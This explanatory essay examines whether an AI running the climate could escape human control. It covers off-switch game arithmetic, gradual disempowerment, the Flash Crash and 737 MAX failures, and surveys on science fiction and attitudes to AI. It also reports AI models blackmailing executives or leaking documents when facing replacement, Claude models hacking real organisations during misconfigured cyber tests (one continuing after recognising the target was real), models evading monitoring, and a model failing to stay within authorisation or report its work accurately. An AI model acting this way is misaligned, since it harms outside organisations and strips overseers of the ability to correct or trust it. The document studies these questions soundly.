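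The answer counters LeCun's point about survival. It is weaker against Pinker's, because a robot can fetch coffee without overthrowing anyone, and the errand gives it no reason to be jealous. A machine that wants to survive has a reason to dominate people only if they might stop it and it could do better by controlling them. Russell also overstates the case when he says that these subgoals come with any objective. Gallow's simplest counterexample is an agent that wants only to destroy itself and can do so. Bostrom claims only that the reason to survive holds under a fairly wide range of conditions, which leaves designers some room to avoid it.

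### Limited goals and short tasks

Even a machine with a goal it can complete may have a reason to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom considers an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. When it has finished, it could use more resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but if checking has no downside for the agent, it never has a reason to stop.

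A small penalty for each check would give the agent a reason to stop checking. Suppose success is worth 1,000 points, there is a 1 per cent chance of an undetected mistake, and each check cuts that chance to a tenth. The first check is worth 9 points, because it reduces the expected loss from 10 to 1. The second is worth 0.9. If the agent loses 1 point for every check, it checks once and stops. A climate machine with a carbon dioxide target of 280 parts per million would similarly need some reason to stop measuring and guarding the air once it reached the target, and its designers would have to remember to include one.

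Short tasks reduce the risk more. If an agent's only goal is to bring a quart of milk as soon as possible, Gallow points out, hoarding resources or developing new technology would only delay the milk. Impatience has a similar effect in Turner and colleagues' main example. When rewards are set at random and the agent cares only about the next one, it is no more likely to head for the part of the world with more options than for the part with fewer.

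Unlike fetching milk, repairing the climate takes decades, and the machine has a reason to avoid being switched off during that time. Operators could divide the work into small jobs, such as removing a certain amount of carbon dioxide this year by an approved method, after which the machine stops and waits. This would weaken its reasons to resist shutdown, provided that it treated each job as complete in itself and had no goal of getting the next one.

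Designers could also subtract points for side effects, including any change the machine makes to its own off switch. Seizing a power station would then lower the machine's score. But the penalty would be another proxy, and it would work better for a warehouse machine than for one whose job is to alter the atmosphere.

### The off-switch game

Russell's proposal to make machines uncertain about what people want is also relevant to whether a machine would let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell (2016), describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan without giving the human a chance to intervene, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off.

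Suppose that the robot has a climate plan with a 90 per cent chance of being worth +10 to people and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −20. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.

If the robot waits and the person always judges correctly, the good plan goes ahead and the person blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The off switch is worth 2 points to the robot because it prevents an expected loss of that size. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it is fairly confident in the plan and being switched off is not one of its goals.

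Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better whenever it is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*.

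This beats acting at once only while *e* is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If the person errs more often than that, the robot expects to serve people better by ignoring them. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate below which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
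| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | None |

The last row shows why a machine gains nothing by deferring if it is certain of its objective and of how well its plan serves that objective. If it knows that the plan is worth +10, a person can do no better than let it go ahead. An order to stop gives the machine no new information about the plan and shows only that the person has made a mistake. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell imagines people shouting that such a machine is destroying the world, and the machine replying that it is just carrying out the optimal plan for its objective.

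Certainty can also be misplaced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that perfectly understands someone's values might be missing a fact she has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous.

The choice changes again if the bad outcome is worth −1,000 instead of −20. Acting at once is then worth −91, and waiting is worth 9 − 109*e*. The robot should wait if the person errs less than about 8 per cent of the time, and otherwise switch itself off. It should not go ahead alone at any error rate. A machine that took even a modest chance of catastrophe seriously would therefore be more likely to do too little than to override people.

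Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder model of human error, in which people are less likely to make a mistake when more is at stake. This model suits climate policy less well than it suits many everyday decisions, because a climate plan can look harmless for decades, as one did in Strnad and colleagues' simulation.

They also accept that machines should sometimes ignore people. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child is a poor judge of its driving. But a superintelligence might regard all adults in much the same way, which is how Asimov's Machines come to overrule their opponents. The off-switch game does not rule this out, because the machine's behaviour in it depends on how much it trusts its own judgement compared with ours.

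Making the machine permanently unsure about what people want only partly solves the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is easier to correct but less useful. The loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from, which would be very large for a climate machine.

The robot in the game also has only one way to learn what people want, which is to observe how they use the switch. "The Off-Switch Game" points out that if the robot had another source of information, it might have a reason to disable the switch first, learn what it needs to know, and then decide about the plan. Russell suggests that machines could learn a great deal about human preferences from books, including novels. As a machine learned more, it would move down the table and have less reason to wait, which is dangerous if it has become confident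 in something false.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the setting more realistic by having the person first communicate a preference, which the robot uses to estimate what she wants. When the person's reasoning is limited, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants, though that uncertainty may not always be enough.

Neither game describes how developers usually train AI. Russell says that agents trained by common forms of reinforcement learning contain no representation of their objective. The reward shapes their behavior from outside, so they cannot be uncertain about whether it is the right one. If a language model accepts correction, it probably does so because training has rewarded this, and the theorems do not guarantee that it will continue to.

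### Simulated offices and borrowed stories

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether language models would harm people when the models' goals or continued operation were at risk. It placed models from several developers in fictional companies as office agents that could read and send email. In some versions, the model received information that the company was about to replace it, and in others the company's plans conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions. Some models blackmailed an executive or leaked confidential documents.

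These simulations show that a model can choose harmful means without being told to do harm. They are poor evidence of how often a model would do so in a real office, because the experimenters deliberately removed most of the harmless options.

Another possible explanation for the results is that the model was continuing a familiar plot, with no concern for its own survival. An email about an executive's secret, shortly before he shuts down an AI, reads like a scene from a thriller, and language models learn from text that includes stories about HAL 9000 and essays by researchers who worry about AI. The more general worry that writing about AIs that misbehave may teach AIs to misbehave is called "self-fulfilling misalignment".

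In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by training four small language models from scratch on different collections of text. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most material about AI and unfriendly portrayals of other intelligent machines, including HAL, which removed about 9 per cent of the main training text. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added specially generated documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other, and included news articles, research papers, science-fiction passages and film plots.

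Each model then answered thousands of questions in which an AI must choose between two actions. The bad choice always offered an instrumental advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values.

| Training text | Bad choices on topics the added documents covered | Bad choices on other topics |
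|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The objection is therefore at least partly right, because the documents about AI changed the models' choices. However, the bad examples had a much smaller effect than the good ones, and none on topics the documents had not covered. With two possible answers, a model choosing at random would make the bad choice half the time, so the 45 and 51 per cent figures may partly reflect models that had not clearly learned how an AI assistant should behave.

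The models then went through the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When their instructions also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good examples made the bad choice 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model that had read extra bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. However, some models that read the bad examples only near the end of their initial training remained worse afterwards.

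The experiment used models far smaller than the leading ones, and they only chose between written answers. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the training runs and see how much the results varied by chance. The filter removed news and research along with fiction, so the main comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from stories.

A model that is imitating a story can still do harm. An executive whose secret reaches the whole company is no better off because the model was following a plot. But the cause of the behaviour affects the remedy. If the model has picked up a role from its training text, developers can give it a better role. Changing the text may do little if the model resists shutdown because that helps it reach its goal, and in that case the problem should get worse as models become better at planning.

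The results for the well-behaved examples favour the second remedy, at least for small models. The bad choices offered the same advantages to all four models, but the model trained on the well-behaved examples rarely made them. Many of its extra documents showed an AI considering the harmful option and deciding against it, whereas the filtered model's training data contained very little about such situations. Adding a story in which HAL considers killing the crew and decides not to might be more useful for training than removing stories about HAL.

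## Whether people would hand over control without testing

An AI that manages the climate can resist its operators only if they have already given it the means to do so. In most versions of the story, it runs the power stations from the start. *Colossus* does show a president handing over control, but Pinker thinks real people would not do this.

### The safety record

Pinker says the story requires people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, "yet so idiotic that they would give it control of the universe" without testing it. Minsky raised a similar objection in 1984, but Pinker adds evidence from the history of accidents. At the start of the 20th century, Western societies tolerated very high rates of death and injury in factories, in homes and on the roads. Death rates from such accidents have since fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks, and often by 99 per cent. He credits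 governments and engineers, who studied the accident statistics and responded with regulations, safety devices and better designs. He sees no reason why the same societies would suddenly give an untested machine control of the physical world.

Pinker even cites Russell in support of his view in *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science essay adapted from one of Pinker's books. Russell had remarked that civil engineers never talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because they just call it building bridges. Pinker takes this to mean that safety is an ordinary part of engineering. Russell probably meant it as a criticism, since he thinks AI researchers who give machines fixed objectives are doing bad engineering.

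Russell replied to Pinker in 2019 that a culture of safety, when it works, consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them, so it is odd to cite that culture as a reason to stop pointing them out. He added that the same culture had produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and global warming.

Russell's examples of nuclear accidents partly support Pinker. People reacted so strongly to the accidents that, by Russell's own figures, the world added nuclear capacity between 1991 and 2010 at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. Societies that give up a useful technology out of fear are not careless. But they reacted only after the accidents, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test.

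Global warming is a better example for Russell's purposes. Nobody can point to the day it happened, the damage comes decades after the emissions, and many of the people who suffer it did little to cause it. Accident statistics of the kind Pinker describes would not have given much warning.

Accident deaths also fell partly because engineers had accidents to study. They could learn from thousands of car crashes because each crash killed few people, if any, and resembled many others. They could not learn this way from a climate machine that killed everyone the first time it failed.

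Testing beforehand would help, but rare failures are hard to rule out. If a machine has a chance *p* of causing a disaster each time it runs, the chance of *n* harmless runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* harmless runs, its testers can be 95 per cent confident only that *p* is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, a thousand harmless runs would rule out a failure rate above roughly 1 in 330. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million harmless runs, all resembling the machine's real work. Testers could run a climate machine on simulated planets, but the simulations would contain only the effects that the designers had thought to include.

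### The brain in a vat

Pinker also makes an argument that doesn't depend on people being cautious. He says that without human cooperation, a power-hungry AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". To improve itself, it would need its victims' help to build faster processors, the infrastructure that feeds them and robots to act for it. In the Popular Science essay he quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligent AI that designs a better microprocessor in an instant but then has to manufacture it. Chip factories need enormous amounts of energy, materials from all over the world and airlocked rooms full of specialised equipment. Pinker also advises against building a computer that is malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof.

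This argument works well against a program that makes itself all-powerful overnight. It is much weaker against the climate story, because there the operators want to cooperate. They built the machine to change how the world produces energy, and it can't do that in isolation. Williamson's humanoids in "With Folded Hands" also got all the help they needed by being useful. The plausibility of the climate story therefore depends on how much control people would give to a machine that kept doing its work well, and whether they would notice how much they had given it.

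### Slow adoption or gradual surrender

The fullest case for expecting people to stay in charge is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models' behavior outside the laboratory is hard to predict.

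Narayanan and Kapoor think people's caution about handing over control would stop a literal-minded machine early. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything more important. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this sequence of harder and harder trials as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology.

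A faulty system can still get through early trials, as one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows. Epic, an American health-records company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool appeared accurate when the company tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing were based partly on the treatment for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals are right to adopt such tools slowly, but some hospitals were already using this one when the fault came to light.

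They also expect competition to favour safety. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and now leads, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and dropped out. They acknowledge that social media went differently, because a company rarely faces consequences for harm that nobody can trace to its product. A climate machine would probably be more like social media. Investigators can examine a car after a crash, but a failed harvest has many possible causes, and it may take years to work out how much a change in climate policy contributed.

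The essay leaves out military AI, which involves classified systems and different pressures, so its reassurance does not extend to the president in *Colossus*.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect competition to weaken human oversight. As AI gets better at choosing investments and suppliers, a company that insists on strict oversight would become slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. Managers who refuse to hand over decisions would lose business to those who agree. Companies would also stop training people for work they expect machines to do, which would make the machines harder to do without. Human supervisors could not keep up with the amount and speed of the work, so their supervision would become a formality.

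Kulveit and colleagues think this would eventually weaken people's hold on the economy and the state. Modern economies serve people largely because they depend on people. In the United States, workers' pay has made up about 60 per cent of economic output for more than a century, and they spend it on things they want. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers and the things they want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. In the worst case, people could no longer afford land and energy because AI systems made more profitable use of both.

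This account explains how machines could come to run a great deal without anyone making one extremely foolish decision, a step missing from Russell's story. Unlike his story, it has no vague goal and no single AI in command. It also doesn't require any machine to seek power or anyone to misread an order.

A sensible company might give up control that the public would want it to keep if most of the damage would fall on others. In an invented example, a power company can save $1 million a year by letting an AI act without an engineer's approval, but this creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a blackout that would cost the company $200 million and everyone else $2 billion. The company's expected loss is $0.2 million a year, so it expects to gain $0.8 million a year by dismissing the engineer. The total expected loss is $2.2 million a year, more than twice the saving. If the law made the company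 pay for all the damage, it would keep the engineer.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on such laws. They accept that companies in many industries, including steamboats and meatpacking, competed by neglecting safety until regulation forced them to bear the cost. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that regulation will keep up, partly because AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Much of the disagreement is therefore about politics and would remain even if both sides agreed on what AI systems could do.

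They are closer on some practical points. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action either, because the person usually ends up approving everything without scrutiny, or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer monitoring, strict limits on what a system can reach, and devices that stop it automatically when something goes wrong. They also expect people to be constantly tempted to let AI do larger tasks from beginning to end, though they think the added risk will restrain them. In a follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they acknowledge that many readers accept their economics but are unconvinced by their views on safety.

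Slow adoption would give people time to notice what was happening, but it doesn't determine how the process would end. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately avoid looking beyond the next few decades. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies a weakness in the gradual scenarios, which all assume that technical progress in AI continues without interruption.

### What machines already run

People have already delegated some control over electricity and money, mostly where they are too slow to do the work. On a power grid, automatic switches cut off a faulty line in a fraction of a second, and control programs adjust the output of power stations every few seconds to match demand. As of 2026, grid companies use newer kinds of AI mainly to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. People in control rooms still make most decisions that take minutes or hours.

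Financial markets have gone further. Programs place most of the orders on the big American stock exchanges, choosing the price and timing within limits their owners set. The exchanges halt all trading if share prices fall too far in a day, starting at a drop of 7 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues say that companies have already delegated some choices in trading, logistics and product recommendation to algorithms, but that individual people still guide most economic activity.

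Narayanan and Kapoor see nuclear power stations as a good model, where narrow automatic tools do the work that needs superhuman speed and people keep overall control.

No comparable controls exist for the climate. The carbon dioxide in the air comes from power stations, cars, cement works, ships and cleared forests, which belong to millions of owners under nearly 200 governments. A machine that controlled every power station on Earth would still not control cars or cattle. The nearest thing to a single control would be solar geoengineering, which researchers have let programs control only in simulations. A climate machine would need a very large number of separate permissions to gain the power it has in the story, and a government could refuse or withdraw any of them.

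This makes a sudden handover very unlikely. It does less to prevent a gradual one, since each owner might give permission for an ordinary reason, such as cheaper electricity. A gradual handover would probably involve many systems from competing companies, which would not share a goal unless someone connected them. Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy of giving each system access only to what its task requires would help keep them separate.

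### Two automation failures

The two best-known recent failures of automation involved nothing like a superintelligence, but they are useful examples because the people involved were competent and had delegated only a small part of their work.

On 6 May 2010, an investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to an index of large American companies. It left the timing to a program. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the program was instructed to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

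The order used trading volume to gauge how much the market could absorb. That afternoon, high-speed trading programs were rapidly buying the contracts from one another and selling them again, so volume was high even though few traders wanted to keep them. The selling program therefore sold faster while prices fell. It finished in about 20 minutes, although an earlier sale of that size had taken the same firm more than five hours. At the lowest point of what became known as the Flash Crash, the Dow Jones share index was down about 9 per cent.

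Each program had presumably passed its owner's tests. Nobody had tested them together, and probably nobody could have, since trading firms keep their methods secret. People still dispute how much each cause contributed. US prosecutors later charged a trader in London who had placed large fake orders that day.

An automatic mechanism at the futures exchange stopped the fall by pausing trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices then began to recover, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the episode as an example of successful learning, because regulators introduced new curbs on trading afterwards.

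In the second case, 346 people died in two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. Boeing had fitted the plane with larger engines, which changed how it handled, and added software that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the software repeatedly forced the nose down until the plane crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in much the same way in March 2019.

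Aviation is one of the most carefully tested industries, and Boeing did test the software. But the company assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction within seconds and know what to do. American accident investigators found that it had not simulated what pilots would face if the sensor failed, with several alarms going off at once. It had also left the software out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and had promised airlines that their 737 pilots would not need expensive simulator training. This pressure is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe, though Boeing was delegating only one small task.

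After the first crash, regulators let the plane keep flying and reminded pilots of the emergency procedure. After the second, they grounded it worldwide, and U.S. airlines did not fly it again for about 20 months.

The two failures also differ in how easily people could stop them. A five-second pause in a futures market costs almost nothing. Grounding an aircraft type for 20 months cost Boeing many billions of dollars, and regulators might have done it sooner if it had been cheaper. Switching off a machine that ran a continent's electricity would cost even more, especially once the people who used to do its work had retired. Operators might leave a climate machine running because they could not manage without it, even if it did nothing to stop them switching it off.

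### The misconfigured tests of 2026

In 2026, several AI models did harm while people were testing them, but the story's critics assume that testing would prevent the disaster.

The best-documented cases after the break-in at Hugging Face come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, Anthropic began searching its own test records. It found that in six of 141,006 test runs, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, with three organisations affected in total.

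In the exercises, the models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that helped run the tests. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were part of the exercise would probably have prevented the incidents, so the incidents involved underspecified goals as well as faulty test environments.

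The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and continued its attack. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. Code it released ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. An unreleased research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

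Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but admits that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company has an obvious interest in that description, and Opus 4.7's behaviour does not fit it very well. Anthropic said it was arranging for METR to review the cases independently.

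The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but nobody noticed any of them until late July. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusion themselves. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding any, and would have had to read more than 15,000 for an even chance. A reviewer who knew what to look for could have done much better. Once Anthropic had a reason to search, it identified all three incidents by the second day.

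These results fit Pinker's image of a brain in a vat fairly well. Mythos 5 opened online accounts without help, but it tried several ways of getting money and all of them failed. None of the models gained control of anything comparable to a power station.

His picture of the people is less accurate. Anthropic and Irregular both specialise in this kind of work, and they were testing the models because they did not yet know what the models could do. Each made an ordinary mistake about how somebody else had set up a computer, then failed to check it for months. Neither had decided to give an AI free access to the internet. This shows that a machine can end up with access that no one meant to give it, even when everybody involved is trying to be careful, but it does not make it likely that anyone would give an untested machine control of the climate.

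Other cases came out over the following months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California sued the company in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleged that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these accusations.

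### Pauses and corrections

The companies' reactions fit Pinker's account better than the incidents do. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. In August, *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reported that OpenAI had halted the training of its most advanced models for two weeks after finding safety risks in its next model, Astra.

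In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused training again. During the pause, it blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The Straits Times reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October.

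Testing also caught a problem before it reached the public. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. An AI managing the climate that exceeded its authority and gave a misleading account of its work would be hard to correct through the regular human review that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

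So developers do sometimes stop, and in 2026 they did so although no law required it. These interruptions lasted only weeks, so they are only weak evidence against the gradual scenarios' assumption of uninterrupted progress. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company said it decided this independently of any safety incidents.

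The models were also easy to pause, because most were still in training and no hospital or power company depended on them. Pausing delayed OpenAI's work and may have lost it some customers. The pause is weaker evidence about what people would do with a system that had been running part of the electricity supply for ten years.

In a pilot review earlier in 2026, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it had in use, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside groups, including METR, what it calls "deep access" to its models and systems, a decision ITPro attributes partly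 to political pressure.

OpenAI has also moved towards the practices of older industries. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the first reports that the company was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large training run that uses reinforcement learning. These would be modelled on the "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI concedes that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. Pinker assumed in 2019 that engineers would follow roughly this process as a matter of course, but in September 2026 OpenAI still described it as an aspiration.

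Competition remains the main reason to doubt that such caution will last. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry limit how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers can show they have adequate safeguards. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be careful without losing ground to its rivals. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

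The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some kinds of improvement. InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot check the scores OpenAI has published, and that the proposal does not specify how to enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

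## What science fiction does to expectations of AI

Governments are more likely to impose limits on AI if voters want them, and many voters saw a powerful AI in a film long before they used a real one. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 American poll in which only 19 per cent of people said they had seen none of several AI films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

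The evidence that these films make people afraid of AI is weak. People readily recall frightening machines, but those who watch a lot of science fiction often support new technology at least as much as other people do.

### How a story might change a belief

Cultivation is the theory that repeated exposure to media portrayals gradually shapes beliefs about the world. George Gerbner and his colleagues developed it in the 1970s to explain the effects of television. Someone who sees a lot of crime on the screen, for example, might overestimate the crime in their own town. Later researchers applied the theory to single genres, because different genres portray different things. If cultivation happens with AI, heavy viewers of science fiction should hold beliefs about AI that are closer to the genre's usual portrayals than light viewers do.

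Narrative transportation means being absorbed in a story. Psychologists think it makes stories more persuasive, partly because an absorbed viewer is less inclined to argue with what the story implies. If so, one gripping film could change somebody's mind, and the effect should depend on how absorbed they were rather than how many hours they had watched.

People can also use fiction as shared shorthand. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, take this idea from earlier research on British focus groups, whose members used fiction more to illustrate their points than as a source of facts. The shorthand can spread to people who have never seen the film it comes from. It may also change which futures people can easily picture without changing which ones they expect.

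New York police cancelled a contract for robotic dogs in 2021. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) recounts that city council members had compared the dogs to the machines that hunt people in an episode of *Black Mirror*. The comparison could affect people's views of the dogs even if nobody on the council thought the episode was a forecast.

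### Surveys of viewers

The simplest way to look for cultivation is to ask people what they watch and what they think. For *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) surveyed 287 people. They recruited 132 of them at a London showing of *Blade Runner*, for which the audience had bought tickets without knowing the film, and the rest online. Participants marked on a list which robot films they had seen and answered 11 questions about negative attitudes to robots.

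People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes. The correlation was −0.28, so the number of films seen accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in attitudes. *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, which all have likeable robots, were also each weakly linked to friendlier attitudes. *The Terminator* and *2001* had no measurable link to attitudes.

This counts against the idea that robot films generally put people off robots, but it doesn't show that the films reassure anyone. As Riek and colleagues point out, people who enjoy science fiction are probably already interested in technology. The audience at a *Blade Runner* event is also an unrepresentative sample of the public.

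Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) dealt with part of this problem in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* by surveying the same people twice. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and reached 1,205 of them again about six months later. They scored each person's support for AI from 0 to 4, using three questions about developing AI, funding it with public money and banning it. If watching science fiction changes people's views, the scores of frequent viewers should have changed more between the surveys than those of people who started with similar views but watched less.

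Watching science fiction was not linked overall to support for AI in March or to the change in support afterwards. Viewers were more favourable to AI only in some groups, though other researchers have since cited the survey as showing this of science-fiction viewers in general.

One such group was people who regularly followed technology news. Among them, the statistical model predicted an autumn support score of 2.89 for regular viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. Among people who never followed technology news, the predicted scores were nearly the same, at 2.40 and 2.33. News about AI was mostly favourable at the time. Brewer and colleagues analysed 114 stories, of which 55 per cent presented AI as progress and 33 per cent as a danger. They suggest that such coverage made the friendly machines in films seem more plausible and the menacing ones less so.

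Conversation had the opposite effect. Regular viewers who often talked about technology with friends, relatives or colleagues had a predicted score of 1.77, compared with 2.65 for regular viewers who never did. Frightening machines may be better to talk about than helpful ones. This fits the shorthand account better than the cultivation account, because the films seem to have mattered when people used them in conversation.

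These differences are smaller than they look. All the combinations of viewing, news and conversation that the researchers tested added less than one percentage point to the variation their model explained. The predicted scores also describe people at the extremes, and few respondents can have both watched science fiction and discussed technology nearly every day.

The link between watching science fiction and attitudes to technology is clearer for technologies that do not exist yet. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about mind uploading, which would copy a human mind into a computer, and terraforming, which would make other planets habitable. Few people have experience of these technologies or of a machine that runs the world's systems, so these attitudes may be a better guide to the climate scenario than attitudes to AI in general.

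People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of mind uploading and terraforming. Going from the lowest of four viewing levels to the highest was associated with about 0.9 points more support for mind uploading, on a scale from 0 to 4, and about 0.5 points more for terraforming. Frequent science-fiction viewers also thought terraforming slightly more likely to happen. Total television and film viewing did not correlate significantly with any of these attitudes, so any cultivation effect would come from science fiction specifically.

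The same survey offers some support for narrative transportation. People who felt more immersed in science fiction were more likely to support terraforming and to expect both technologies. But the researchers gave an immersion score of zero to everyone who rarely watched the genre, so the score partly measures how often people watch it. They also questioned people only once, so the survey can't show whether the immersion or the views came first. People who already want to live on Mars may choose to watch films about it and find them absorbing.

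Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020 and asked where they got information about AI. Only 228 people, or 19 per cent, thought AI could take over the world, while 624 thought it could replace human jobs. Those who got information from entertainment were no more likely than others to think a takeover was possible.

People's beliefs differed more depending on whether they thought entertainment portrays AI realistically. The percentages below are based on the counts that Nader and colleagues report and exclude people who had no view about realism.

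| Belief | People who found portrayals realistic (455) | People who found them unrealistic (175) |
|---|---|---|
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| Optimistic about the future of AI | 66% | 44% |

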